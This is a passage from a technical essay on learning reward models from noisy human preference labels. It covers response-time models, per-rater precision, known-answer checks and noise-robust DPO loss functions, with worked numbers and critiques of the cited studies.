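Fisher information shows the same problem locally. The log odds change by 1 for each unit of η, by β for each unit of Δ, and by Δ for each unit of β. Each entry of the information matrix is q(1 − q), where q is the choice probability, times the product of two of these slopes:

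| q(1 − q) × | η | Δ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| **η** | 1 | β | Δ |
| **Δ** | β | β² | βΔ |
| **β** | Δ | βΔ | Δ² |

The second row is β times the first, and the third row is Δ times the first. The matrix therefore has rank one, so a label measures only one combination of the three unknowns. The middle entry, β²q(1 − q), is the earlier figure for the information about the gap, and it applies only if the developer already knows β and η.

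Raising the reward difference Δ from 2 to 2.02 while lowering the attention parameter β from 0.1 to 0.099 changes the choice probability by only about 0.000005, so the two settings are hard to tell apart from labels on this pair. Collecting more labels on the same pair multiplies every entry of the Fisher information matrix by the same number, which leaves its rank at one. Labels collected under different conditions have different slopes with respect to Δ and β, so adding their information matrix can raise the rank.

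### Assumptions that make the reward recoverable

If every pair has the same precision and no default, the labels determine the rewards up to scale. The loop test can refute this assumption but can't confirm it.

If the developer rules out defaults but lets precision vary, the labels still determine the order of any two outputs unless raters split evenly between them. Precision can't be negative, so the majority must favor the output with the higher reward. In the example where careless comparisons led a Bradley–Terry fit to rank B above A, the three majorities give the correct order of A, B, C. However, the labels don't determine the size of the gaps between rewards. If the log odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2 for A–B, A–C and B–C, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit with precisions of 0.4, 0.2 and 2, but rewards of 10, 1 and 0 fit equally well with precisions of 0.044, 0.04 and 2.

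Outputs of known value can settle the size. Suppose raters compare long answers with short ones:

1. When the two are equally good, 62% choose the long answer. The log odds are 0.5, so η = 0.5.
2. When the long answer is better by a known 2 points, 67% choose it. The log odds are 0.7, so β = (0.7 − 0.5)/2 = 0.1.
3. In a new pair, 71% choose the long answer. The log odds are 0.9, so Δ = (0.9 − 0.5)/0.1 = 4.

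A Bradley–Terry fit would have estimated 0.9. But dividing by a small β magnifies sampling error, so an error of one percentage point in the 71% moves the estimate by about half a point of reward. The correction also assumes that raters notice the differences in the new pair as easily as those in the test pairs, which is doubtful if the developer planted the test errors by hand.

The remaining option is to have raters judge the same pair under different conditions. If raters first judge a pair quickly and then carefully, and the default stays the same,

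ℓ_careful − ℓ_quick = (β_careful − β_quick)Δ.

The default cancels, and the direction of the shift shows which output is better. To learn how much better it is, the developer also needs to know how much the precision changed. Showing the two outputs in both orders works similarly. Swapping them reverses a default towards whichever comes first, so averaging the two log odds removes that default, but not one towards the longer answer.

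The assumption that the default stays the same can fail, because under rational inattention a rater who looks more closely also relies less on expectations. In the earlier example with the longer answers, when the longer answer really was better, halving the information cost from 4 to 2 lowered the share of raters who chose it from 94% to 87%. A developer who attributed the whole drop to closer reading would wrongly conclude that the shorter answer was better.

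### Choices and times in the drift-diffusion model

Psychologists usually relate choices to response times with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, the rater's accumulated evidence starts at zero and changes by an average of Δ per unit of time, plus random noise. The rater chooses the first output if the evidence reaches +a before −a, and the second if it reaches −a first. The barrier a measures caution, since a rater with a higher barrier waits for more evidence.

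Two averages give the main formulas, with the noise scaled to a variance of 1 per unit of time:

1. The quantity e^(−2Δ × evidence) starts at 1. Drift lowers its average and noise raises it by the same amount, so the average is still 1 when the rater stops.
2. If P is the probability of stopping at +a, then P e^(−2aΔ) + (1 − P) e^(2aΔ) = 1. Solving for P gives P = σ(2aΔ).
3. The average evidence at the end is aP − a(1 − P), which equals a tanh(aΔ).
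4. Evidence grows by Δ per unit of time, so this average is also Δ times the mean time. Dividing by Δ gives

mean time = (a/Δ) tanh(aΔ).

When the gap is zero, the mean decision time is a². The choice rule is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2a, so in this model a rater with low precision (a small β) is one who stops early.

Labels alone reveal only the product aΔ. Times add a second equation. Let m = 2P − 1 be the average choice, coded as +1 for the first output and −1 for the second, and let T be the mean time. Then m/T = Δ/a, while half the log odds equal aΔ. Multiplying and dividing these gives

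Δ² = (ℓ/2)(m/T) and a² = (ℓ/2)(T/m).

Δ and m have the same sign. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) tests an estimator based on the first of these equations.

For the close pair, Δ = 0.2 and β = 1, so a = 0.5 and the mean time is 0.25. For the hidden difference, Δ = 2 and β = 0.1, so a = 0.05 and the mean time is 0.0025. Raters split 55–45 on both pairs, but the careless answers arrive 100 times faster. If raters average a minute on the close pair, they average 0.6 seconds on the hidden difference.

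A developer would notice this with very little data. Near an even split, individual times have a standard deviation of about 82% of their mean, so ten labels measure the mean to within about 26%. But ten labels give almost no information about which answer is better, because the standard error of their log odds is 0.63, three times the log odds themselves.

### A difference that raters look for and miss

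Xing concludes that response time is enough for a labeling project to distinguish a near-tie from a large gap that raters missed. That is true if raters missed the gap because they stopped early. But they may have read both answers at a normal pace and found little in the text to show which name was current.

We can model such raters by letting evidence drift at rate kΔ, where k measures how clearly the difference shows. Replacing Δ with kΔ in both formulas gives β = 2ak. This makes β lower when the rater stops early, which lowers a, or when the evidence is faint, which lowers k.

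| Comparison | Δ | k | a | Choose the better answer | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pair | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 55% | 0.25 |
| Hidden difference, raters stop early | 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 55% | 0.0025 |
| Hidden difference, faint evidence | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 55% | 0.25 |

The close pair and the faint difference have the same drift and barrier, so they produce the same choices and the same distribution of response times. Because k and Δ appear only as a product, no amount of timing data can distinguish the two cases.

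The problem is smaller in the laboratory, where the model originated. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) explain in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* that psychologists developed the model for tasks in which they could measure the strength of the stimulus, so they had to estimate only k, which is how strongly the stimulus affected choices. In reward learning, the strength of the stimulus is unknown and has to be estimated.

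False beliefs cause a similar problem. For the rater who is 80% sure of Zuma, the evidence drifts at the expected gap of −1.2. Choices and response times together recover this gap accurately, but the gap reflects the rater's mistaken belief.

### Times help most on easy pairs

Response times are most useful for measuring gaps that raters see clearly. When the developer knows the barrier, the Fisher information from a label and its decision time together equals the mean decision time. The table compares this with the information from the label alone, for a = 0.5.

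| Gap Δ | Correct labels | Label alone | Label and time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.190 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.120 | 6.8 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.062 | 186 |

Raters almost always choose the better output whether the gap is 4 or 8, but they decide about twice as fast at 8, so response times help tell the two gaps apart. On a close pair, response times add nothing once the developer knows a. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* also concludes, from theory and simulations, that response times help when preferences are strong and neither help nor hurt much when they are weak.

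Most reward modeling data contain only one label per pair, so a developer can't average the times for each pair. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, propose a loss function for this case. With a = 1, the gap equals the mean choice divided by the mean time. The obvious method is to predict the mean time t for each pair and choose the gap r that minimizes the average of

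(Y − r t)²,

where Y is the choice, coded as +1 or −1. If the predicted time is 10% too high, the estimated gap is 9% too low. Their loss adds a correction based on the recorded time T and a rough first estimate of the gap, r₀:

(Y − (T − t) r₀ − r t)².

Suppose the time t is too high by a fraction e and the first estimate r₀ is too high by a fraction f. Minimizing the loss for one pair then gives a final gap that is off by a fraction ef/(1 + e). With errors of 10% in t and 20% in r₀, the final gap is off by 1.8%. Statisticians call such a loss Neyman-orthogonal, because small errors in the auxiliary estimates have no first-order effect on the result.

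For rewards that are a weighted sum of features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when the learner uses only labels, but polynomially when it also uses response times. In one simulation, with 2,000 pairs and a high barrier of 2.5, the new loss cut the average squared error in the reward from 20.2 to 10.1. Regret fell by only 18% and was nearly as low with the uncorrected loss. Better estimates of large gaps often don't change which output is best.

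All the response times were simulated with the drift-diffusion model itself, including those for a dataset of real image comparisons. The results therefore show that the method works if raters follow the model, but they don't show whether real raters do.

### When haste looks like strong preference

Estimators that assume the same barrier for everyone can make the errors from inattention worse. For the raters who stop early on the hidden difference, the average choice divided by the mean time is 40, which equals Δ/a = 2/0.05. A learner that assumes the usual barrier of 0.5 multiplies 40 by 0.5 and estimates a gap of 20 instead of 2, so near-random clicks look like an overwhelming preference. When the barrier is unknown, the developer can estimate it along with the gap, but only for groups of comparisons that share the same barrier.

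*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a shared barrier to solve another problem, which is that raters want different things. Suppose 80% of raters value output A 1 point above B, and 20% value B 8 points above A. B is better by 0.8 points on average, but with a barrier of a = 0.5, 58% of the labels favor A. The minority decides almost four times as fast, and this difference in speed shows how much stronger their preference is.

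Their estimator multiplies each label by a weight that is larger for faster answers. The weights are chosen so that each rater's weighted labels average to that rater's own gap. Averaging the weighted labels over all raters then gives the average gap, even if each anonymous rater supplies only one label. They also show how to estimate the shared barrier from the distribution of response times.

If barriers differ between raters, the estimated barrier converges to the lowest one in the group, so a few hasty raters can distort the result for everyone. One proposed remedy is to estimate a separate barrier for each group that the developer can observe, such as each type of task. This doesn't help when careful and careless raters work on the same task.

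Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, make a stronger claim for response times. They study a reward model that adapts to a new rater from examples of that rater's choices, without retraining. They prove that, with choices alone, the model's predictions can stay wrong however many examples it receives, and they report that adding response times removes the error. But the proof covers a transformer with one simplified attention layer, which can apply only a fixed linear rule to the average of the examples. The choices are sufficient in their setting, because the simulated raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, so ordinary logistic regression on enough of a new rater's choices would recover that rater's preferences up to scale.

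### Response times from real people

Tavares, Perona and Rangel's experiment with tilted bars, which Xing reanalyzed, recorded response times as well as choices. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the two bars were equally close to the target angle and 1.4 seconds when the difference in closeness was largest. A response time contained 0.035 bits of information about the size of that difference, compared with 0.0001 bits for a choice.

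Response times are therefore far more informative than labels about the gap's size, but a single response time still supplies only 0.035 bits. The gap took whole-number values from −3 to 3. If all seven values were equally common, identifying the gap's size would take 1.95 bits, so one response time would supply less than 2% of the information needed.

Decision times could also help explain why precision differed sixfold between participants. If it differed only because some people stopped earlier, the barrier would differ sixfold too, and decision times on ties would differ by a factor of 36. A much smaller spread in those times would suggest that some people saw the angles less clearly. None of the trials had a large gap that was unusually hard to see, so the experiment doesn't test whether time reveals hidden differences.

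Two analyses used data from an experiment in which participants chose, based on their own preferences, between a smaller amount of money today and $10 after a delay of up to a year. Echenique and colleagues fitted a model to 100 choices per person and used it to predict 40 others. The average error rate was 6%, and the model predicted better with response times than without.

In their 2026 paper on heterogeneous raters, Echenique and colleagues pooled 13,793 of these choices from 98 people and tried to recover the group's average preferences from anonymous samples. With 5,000 choices, the estimate that used response times was about 3.6 degrees from the target, compared with about 6.5 degrees for a Bradley–Terry fit. Both estimates were close, but the target was itself an average of Bradley–Terry fits to each person's choices, so the test can't show whether response times correct errors that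 the choices share.

Evidence from language model outputs is less encouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) assumes no formula for response times. It sorts each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster ones. Because it uses only the order within each rater's comparisons, differences in speed between raters don't affect it. In simulations, it matched a Bradley–Terry fit with 61% to 83% as much data.

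They then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models. The recorded times gave no useful signal about how strongly raters preferred one answer to another. The researchers suspect that the procedure obscured it, because raters also had to state how strong their preference was, judge several qualities and justify their choices before the clock stopped.

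Ranking comparisons by how well four raters agreed raised accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry fit. However, agreement cannot replace a measure of attention. If all four raters overlook the same outdated name, they will split evenly, and the method will push the estimated gap towards zero, as a standard reward model does.

### Reading time and gaze

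The drift-diffusion model describes only the time spent weighing evidence, but a recorded response time also includes non-decision time, such as reading the question and moving the mouse. For text, non-decision time can be most of the total. Two answers of 300 words each take 150 seconds to read at 240 words per minute. In the bar experiment, the hardest and easiest trials differed by 0.8 seconds. If decision times for text varied by a similar amount, a 1% error in estimated reading time, or 1.5 seconds, would be enough to hide the effect.

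If the developer fails to subtract a constant delay, estimates of large gaps shrink more than estimates of small ones, because raters decide quickly when the gap is large. With a = 0.5 and an unsubtracted delay of 0.0625, a gap of 0.2 is estimated as 0.16, but a gap of 8 is estimated as 4. The gaps stay in the same order, which may be why *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* found that ignoring the delay hardly affected how often its algorithm picked the best option. That test used responses simulated from models fitted to three datasets of real people's responses.

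Sawarni and colleagues state that a small error in the assumed delay has only a second-order effect on their estimate. This seems wrong when the error affects both the recorded times and the predictions fitted to them. The error then cancels in the correction term, T − t, but remains in t, so the estimated gap is too small by an amount roughly proportional to the error.

Echenique and colleagues can estimate a constant delay from the response times, but they leave delays that vary between comparisons to future work. For long answers, they suggest adding a length term to the drift, which could capture a preference for longer or shorter answers. The term can't fully capture reading time, because drift pushes the choice towards one answer, while extra reading delays the choice without favoring either.

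Long response times can also mean that a crowdworker was doing something else. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* suggests using eye tracking to find and remove such responses. Gaze data may also help identify defaults. In the bar experiment, for a given true difference between the bars, each additional second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, about the same as for a full step of true difference. Looking at a bar may have made people choose it, but people may also look longer at the option they are already leaning towards.

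For text, gaze data could identify raters who never looked at the sentence with the president's name and so can't have judged it. Raters who did look at it may still not know who the president is.

The simplest use of timing data doesn't require a model of how raters decide. A rater who labels a pair of 300-word answers in ten seconds hasn't read them, so the developer can ask for another judgment.

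## Weighting raters and correcting for wrong labels in training

A developer can discard a label that arrived too fast to be careful, but most wrong labels look like correct ones. The developer can allow for these in training by counting some labels more than others, or by using a loss function designed for data with some wrong labels. Both approaches need a standard for deciding which labels are wrong. If that standard is agreement with the other labels, training can remove isolated mistakes but reinforces mistakes that most raters share.

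### A precision for each rater

The simplest way to weight raters is to give rater j a precision β_j:

P(better output chosen) = σ(β_jΔ).

Suppose output A is either 1 point better than output B or 1 point worse, with equal probability. A rater with β = 2 picks A, and two raters with β = 0.5 pick B. The log odds that A is better are 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%, even though two of the three raters chose B.

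A developer who doesn't know the raters' precisions can learn only their ratio from the labels. Suppose one rater picks the better output in a pair 73% of the time and another picks it 88% of the time, so their log odds are 1 and 2. The precisions could be 1 and 2 with a reward gap of 1, or 0.25 and 0.5 with a gap of 4, but the second rater is twice as precise either way. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, prove that choices on a pair determine each rater's precision up to a scale set by the pair's reward gap. *Relatively Rational*, a workshop paper, estimates rewards and precisions jointly and also recovers the ratios without calibration data, if all raters share the same values.

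Freedman and colleagues tested their estimator on two simulated raters with precisions of 0.01 and 1. After 1,000 steps, with the estimates rescaled so that the larger was 1, the mean squared error was 0.061. This is a typical error of about 0.25, which is large for a rater whose true precision is 0.01, although they call the result accurate.

It is easy to overlook that a rater's accuracy depends on the reward gap as well as the rater's precision. In a case study by the same researchers, a COVID-19 symptom survey, an antigen test and a laboratory test serve as raters, with precisions of 0.36, 1.32 and 2.54. At a reward gap of 1, their accuracies would be 59%, 79% and 93%, which are plausible for such tests. But in the simulation, a patient without symptoms is worth 7.5 points more than one with a fever, and at that gap even the survey is right 94% of the time.

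Joint estimation also measures reliability only by agreement among raters. In the earlier example, 20 informed raters pick the answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa 88% of the time, and 80 misinformed ones pick it 23% of the time. The developer fits one reward gap for this pair and a precision of at least zero for each group. Because the groups favor opposite answers, no single gap fits both, and the best fit treats one group as guessing. With one label per rater, treating the larger group as guessing lowers the log likelihood by about 12, compared with about 7 for the smaller group. Maximum likelihood therefore gives the informed raters a precision of zero and ranks the Zuma answer first.

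Raters with unusual values can look imprecise for the same reason. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimated precision could correlate with education or cultural background, and that an algorithm that favors "reliable" raters could then stop collecting feedback from some groups.

### Choosing the question and the rater together

A rater who is precise about music may not be precise about law. In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) give each rater a separate precision for each topic and choose the next question and the rater at the same time.

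Their reward is a weighted sum of features, and z is the difference between the two outputs' features. The algorithm tracks the Fisher information matrix H, which describes how precisely the labels so far determine the weights. It picks the question and rater that increase the determinant of H the most, which shrinks the region of plausible weights. Statisticians call this a D-optimal design. A new label adds β²q(1 − q)zzᵀ to H, where q is the predicted choice probability, and this multiplies the determinant by

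1 + β²q(1 − q) × zᵀH⁻¹z.

The first factor after the plus sign is the Fisher information that one label provides about the gap. The second is roughly the variance of the current estimate of that gap. The algorithm therefore favors a rater whose label would be informative about a gap that is still uncertain. The table gives the product of the two factors for some invented candidates.

| Question | Rater | β | Predicted gap | Variance of estimate | Product |
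|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Anyone | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Law, close pair | Lawyer | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Law, close pair | Non-lawyer | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| Law, easy pair | Lawyer | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.009 |
| Law, easy pair | Non-lawyer | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.013 |

The lawyer is the better choice on the close pair and the non-lawyer on the easy one, because the lawyer almost never makes the mistakes that would reveal the size of a large gap. Liu, Shi and Sun conclude that projects should include raters from outside the field. This conclusion seems too strong, because a lawyer's label on a close pair is worth far more than either rater's label on the easy pair, and the argument assumes that non-lawyers make random mistakes rather than share a wrong idea of the law.

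In a simulation with 20 raters, five topics and 1,000 labels, the average error in the estimated weights was 3.30 when the algorithm picked questions and raters at random. Actively choosing both reduced the error to 1.25. Most of that reduction came from choosing the questions, which alone lowered the error to 1.48, while choosing only the raters lowered it to 2.16.

The researchers also built 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot answers. They sorted the raters into 14 groups and the prompts into 22 topics, and allowed 5,000 labels for training. They then used each reward model to pick the best of two to four answers to each prompt. The chosen answers had an average human score of 69.7 after joint selection, 68.7 after random selection, and 68.4 after selecting only the questions. The human scores supplied both the training labels and the measure of success,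 so the test would not expose a mistake that the raters made consistently.

To estimate the precisions for PRISM, the researchers set the precision of all 14 groups on the first topic to 1. Fixing just one of the 308 precisions would have set the scale. Fixing all 14 also assumes that the groups are equally reliable on that topic, which the labels could have contradicted.

### Paying for effort with known-answer questions

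A developer can judge raters by their answers to questions with known answers, instead of by agreement, and base pay on the results. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who chooses a level of effort between 0 and 1. Effort can represent either the share of labels the rater gives attentively, with the rest random, or the rater's precision β. The developer can't observe effort, so it mixes n known-answer questions into the work and pays a bonus if the effort estimated from them is high enough.

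If a rater's effort stayed fixed above the passing standard, the chance of wrongly failing them would shrink exponentially as the number of questions, n, grows. But a rater who wants the bonus for as little work as possible responds to a more accurate test by cutting effort until passing is only just likely, so the result stays uncertain. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that when the contract keeps effort at the level the company wants, the variance of the result falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 questions to 400 cuts the variance by a factor of about 2.3. This uncertainty matters because risk-averse raters need higher pay to accept it.

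The questions must have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. To find them, the researchers take the pairs whose labels an existing reward model predicts with the most certainty. In most of the six datasets they checked, the model's prediction matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs.

If the reward model has learned a mistake that most raters make, this method can mark a well-informed rater as careless. A developer who wants to measure raters' knowledge needs questions with answers from a source other than the labels.

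The researchers ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Each person saw nine pairs of answers and judged which answer in each pair was safer. Two of the pairs decided a bonus worth half the base pay. Half of the participants saw these two as ordinary-looking pairs in which one answer was clearly safer, while the other half saw the same pairs with an added instruction to select a particular answer.

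| Type of check | Accuracy on other pairs, passed both checks | Accuracy on other pairs, failed a check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking questions work better for identifying good raters. The evidence is weak because, with 45 people per condition and seven other pairs each, the 4-point advantage has a standard error of at least about 5 points. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bonus made people work harder.

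### Lowering precision when a bias is likely

Some labels are suspicious because of what the rater chose. People who read that a woman named Linda was a student activist often judge it likelier that she is "a bank teller and a feminist" than that she is "a bank teller", which is impossible. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* asks a language model to estimate the probability b that such a bias explains the label, then sets

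β = σ(k(t − b)),

where t is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, a label with b = 0.2 gets a precision of 0.95 and one with b = 0.8 gets 0.05.

Because β depends on which answer the rater chose, this is a weighting scheme rather than a model of how raters choose. With a reward gap of 1 and the two precisions above, the formula gives the correct answer a probability of σ(0.95) = 72% and the biased answer a probability of σ(−0.05) = 49%, which add up to 121% instead of 100%. The scheme can still overturn a biased majority. If three labels favor the biased answer and one favors the correct answer, the correct answer comes out ahead when its label has more than three times the β of each of the others.

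The researchers trained models on multiple-choice questions with simulated labels, three quarters of which favored the biased answer. Before this training, the model answered correctly 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed β lowered this to about 1.7%, while training with the adjusted β raised it to 67.6%.

Lowering β did not appear to show the direction of a bias in the earlier discussion. In this method, the language model that judges the labels supplies the direction, so the results depend on how well it detects the bias. The gain over fixed β exceeded 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the model detected with over 85% accuracy, but was at most 1 point for the four types on which its accuracy was near chance. The researchers also used questions with known answers to choose k and t and to reverse the model's scores on biases that it consistently got backwards.

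### A loss function that expects flips

If a developer knows only that a share ε of labels are accidental flips, the loss function can correct for them on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derived such a loss for DPO in *Provably Robust DPO*. Let w be the output recorded as the winner and l the one recorded as the loser. The ordinary loss is L(w, l) = −log σ(s), where s is the policy's score for w minus its score for l. The aim is to combine L(w, l) and L(l, w) so that the average over flips equals the loss on the label the rater intended:

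1. Let A be the loss for the intended order and B the loss for the reverse order. Use the combination aL(w, l) + bL(l, w).
2. With probability 1 − ε the recorded order is the intended one, and the combination equals aA + bB. With probability ε it equals aB + bA.
3. The average is [a(1 − ε) + bε]A + [aε + b(1 − ε)]B. It equals A if the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0.
4. Solving the two equations gives a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε).

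The robust DPO loss is therefore

[(1 − ε)L(w, l) − εL(l, w)]/(1 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.2, this is (4/3)L(w, l) − (1/3)L(l, w). Suppose the policy scores the rater's intended choice 1 point above the other output, so A = 0.313 and B = 1.313. The corrected loss is −0.020 for a correctly recorded label and 1.647 for a flipped one. Its average is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, which equals A. The ordinary loss would average 0.513.

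Label smoothing looks similar but does something else. Mitchell's 2023 note on DPO with noisy preferences uses

(1 − ε)L(w, l) + εL(l, w),

with a plus sign and no division. At ε = 0.2, its average over flips is 0.68A + 0.32B, as if 32% of labels were flipped instead of 20%. Suppose raters have β = 1 and the reward gap is 2. With unlimited labels and 20% flips, the ordinary loss gives an estimated gap of 0.99, label smoothing gives 0.56 and the robust loss gives 2. Smoothing keeps the two outputs in the right order, but it adds to the shrinkage that the flips cause.

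Its advantage appears when each pair has only one label. Because L(l, w) = L(w, l) + s, the robust loss simplifies to

L(w, l) − sε/(1 − 2ε).

The second term has no lower limit, so a flexible policy can keep reducing the loss by raising s forever. Repeated labels don't always prevent this. If nine of ten labels favor an output and ε = 0.2, the corrected share is (0.9 − 0.2)/0.6, or 117%, which no finite score difference can produce. With label smoothing at the same ε, a single label stops raising s once the policy gives that label a probability of 80%.

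A third option is the exact negative log-likelihood of the flip model, −log[(1 − ε)σ(s) + εσ(−s)]. For ε = 0.2, the next table compares how strongly each loss pushes the policy towards a recorded label, given the probability the policy already assigns to that label.

| Probability the policy gives the label | Ordinary DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO | Flip likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.12 |
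| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

Robust DPO gives the most weight to labels that are implausible under the policy, including many flipped ones, and relies on other labels to cancel the error. The flip likelihood gives implausible labels almost no weight. This is safer if those labels are wrong, but it makes a mistaken policy harder to correct.

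### Flip rates that depend on the pair

People probably misclick or lose track more often on some pairs than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the flip likelihood but gives each pair its own ε. Its method, FA-DPO, predicts ε with a logistic regression on the lengths of the two answers, their probabilities under the policy and the gap between the scores the policy gives them. Training alternates between this regression and the policy. When the predicted ε exceeds one half, the policy learns from the reversed label.

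All of these features stay the same if the winner and the loser are swapped, so the regression can capture that raters make more mistakes when answers differ a lot in length, but not that they favor the longer one. A preference for longer answers causes wrong labels only when the shorter answer is better, so FA-DPO can't represent the resulting η.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues reversed between 10% and 40% of the labels in two datasets. They calculated a flip probability for each pair from its features and reversed the label if that probability exceeded 0.8. The table shows results for the language model Llama-3.1-8B on the UltraFeedback dataset with 40% of labels reversed. Accuracy is agreement with unaltered labels, and the win rate is against the model before preference training, as judged by GPT-4o.

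| Method | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 65.0% | 56.1% |
| Label smoothing | 65.7% | 56.1% |
| Robust DPO | 64.0% | 55.9% |
| FA-DPO | 78.9% | 68.5% |

A single ε can't correct for flips whose probability depends on the pair. But the test suits FA-DPO unusually well, because the flips followed the same kind of logistic formula that it fits. The researchers made the test harder by letting FA-DPO use only the length features, although the flips could depend on others. Before adding flips, they removed pairs with nearly equal quality scores, so the test contained few close pairs.

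The win rates should also be read with caution. With a smaller model, Pythia-1B, ordinary DPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback fell from 61.8% to 51.9% as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 40%, yet its win rate rose from 60.1% to 64.4%. With 1,000 prompts, the sampling error in each win rate is only about 1.5 points. Evidently, either the judge was responding to something other than how well the model had learned the original labels, or the training runs varied a lot.

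### Letting the model overrule a label

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) is one of two methods from 2026 that use the policy's own scores to decide which labels are wrong. It treats each label as clean, flipped or a tie. To judge which, it takes the recorded winner's score minus the loser's, subtracts the running average of this difference over recent labels, and divides by the standard deviation. A high result supports "clean", a low one "flipped" and one near zero "tie". The loss then mixes ordinary DPO, DPO on the reversed label and a term that pulls the two scores together. Training starts with ordinary DPO and gradually introduces the corrections, with more weight where one of the three explanations is clearly the most likely.

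Because the method subtracts the average score difference, it can give a high weight to a label being flipped even when the policy agrees with that label. Suppose the average difference is 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the policy favors a recorded winner by 0.5. The standardized value is −1.5, and with equal starting weights and neutral settings, the method gives "flipped" a weight of 91%.

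Cho and colleagues reversed labels at random, trained models on the result, and compared each with a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. A reward model judged the answers to 80 questions. PLC-DPO won 66.9% of comparisons with 5% of labels reversed and 61.9% with 30%. ROPO, which can discard suspicious labels but not reverse them, won 55.6% and 56.9%. With 80 questions the standard error is about 5 points, so the gap between the two methods at 30% could be chance. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO's average win rate over DPO was 60.5%, and the next-best method's was 55.5%.

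The corrections were far from exact. With 20% of labels flipped, a randomly chosen flipped label received a higher "flipped" weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one 73% of the time. In another test, the average "flipped" weight was 27% when only 5% of labels had been flipped. Mistakes already in the data may explain some of the excess, but the method probably also reverses many correct labels.

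Like a standard reward model, the tie state can't tell a close pair from a hidden difference.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, are more reluctant to reverse labels. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each label a weight v between 0 and 1 and models its probability as

vσ(s) + (1 − v)σ(−s).

The method uses the label as given when v = 1, ignores it when v = ½, and reverses it when v = 0. With a free weight for each label, the method could treat every disagreement with the policy as a wrong label, so it penalizes moving v below 1. The penalty stops growing once v is small enough, which lets the method reverse a label completely if the policy contradicts it strongly. The developer sets how strong the contradiction must be.

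The weights change in steps. Suppose v starts to fall when the policy disagrees with a label by more than 1 standard deviation, and the penalty levels off at v = 0.5. If the policy doesn't change between steps, a label it disagrees with by 2 standard deviations gets successive weights of 1, 0.73, 0.56, 0.26 and 0. RW-DPO doesn't subtract the average score difference, so a label keeps its full weight whenever the policy agrees with it.

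In fine-tuning tests with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, Luo and colleagues found that ordinary DPO got steadily worse as more labels were flipped, while RW-DPO's win rate did not fall. RW-DPO also beat DPO trained on clean labels and matched the strongest recent method. Its corrections were concentrated more on the flipped labels.

### How much one label can reveal about a flip

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit for any method of this kind. Suppose the developer already knows the exact reward gap and the rater's precision, and half the labels are flipped. With one label per pair, the best possible test still misjudges whether a label was flipped with probability

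1/(1 + e^(βΔ)).

The test's error rate is the rater's ordinary error rate, because a label for the worse output could be a flip or an honest mistake, and the label doesn't show which. At β = 1, the test is wrong 27% of the time for a gap Δ of 1 and 1.8% of the time for a gap of 4. To identify every flip among n labels, βΔ must be of order log n on every pair, and log n is about 10.6 for 40,000 labels. At that value of βΔ, an attentive rater errs about once in 40,000 comparisons.

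Their proof that RW-DPO finds the right reward direction has a similar requirement. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, that the first DPO fit already points in roughly the right direction, and that the typical βΔ grows faster than log n. In effect, apart from the flips, raters must become nearly perfect as the dataset grows, which real raters are unlikely to do.

Honest mistakes are also worth keeping, because their frequency indicates how much better one output is than the other. If 73 of 100 raters choose output A, a method that reverses the other 27 labels turns a modest preference into a unanimous one.

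### Mistakes that every rater makes

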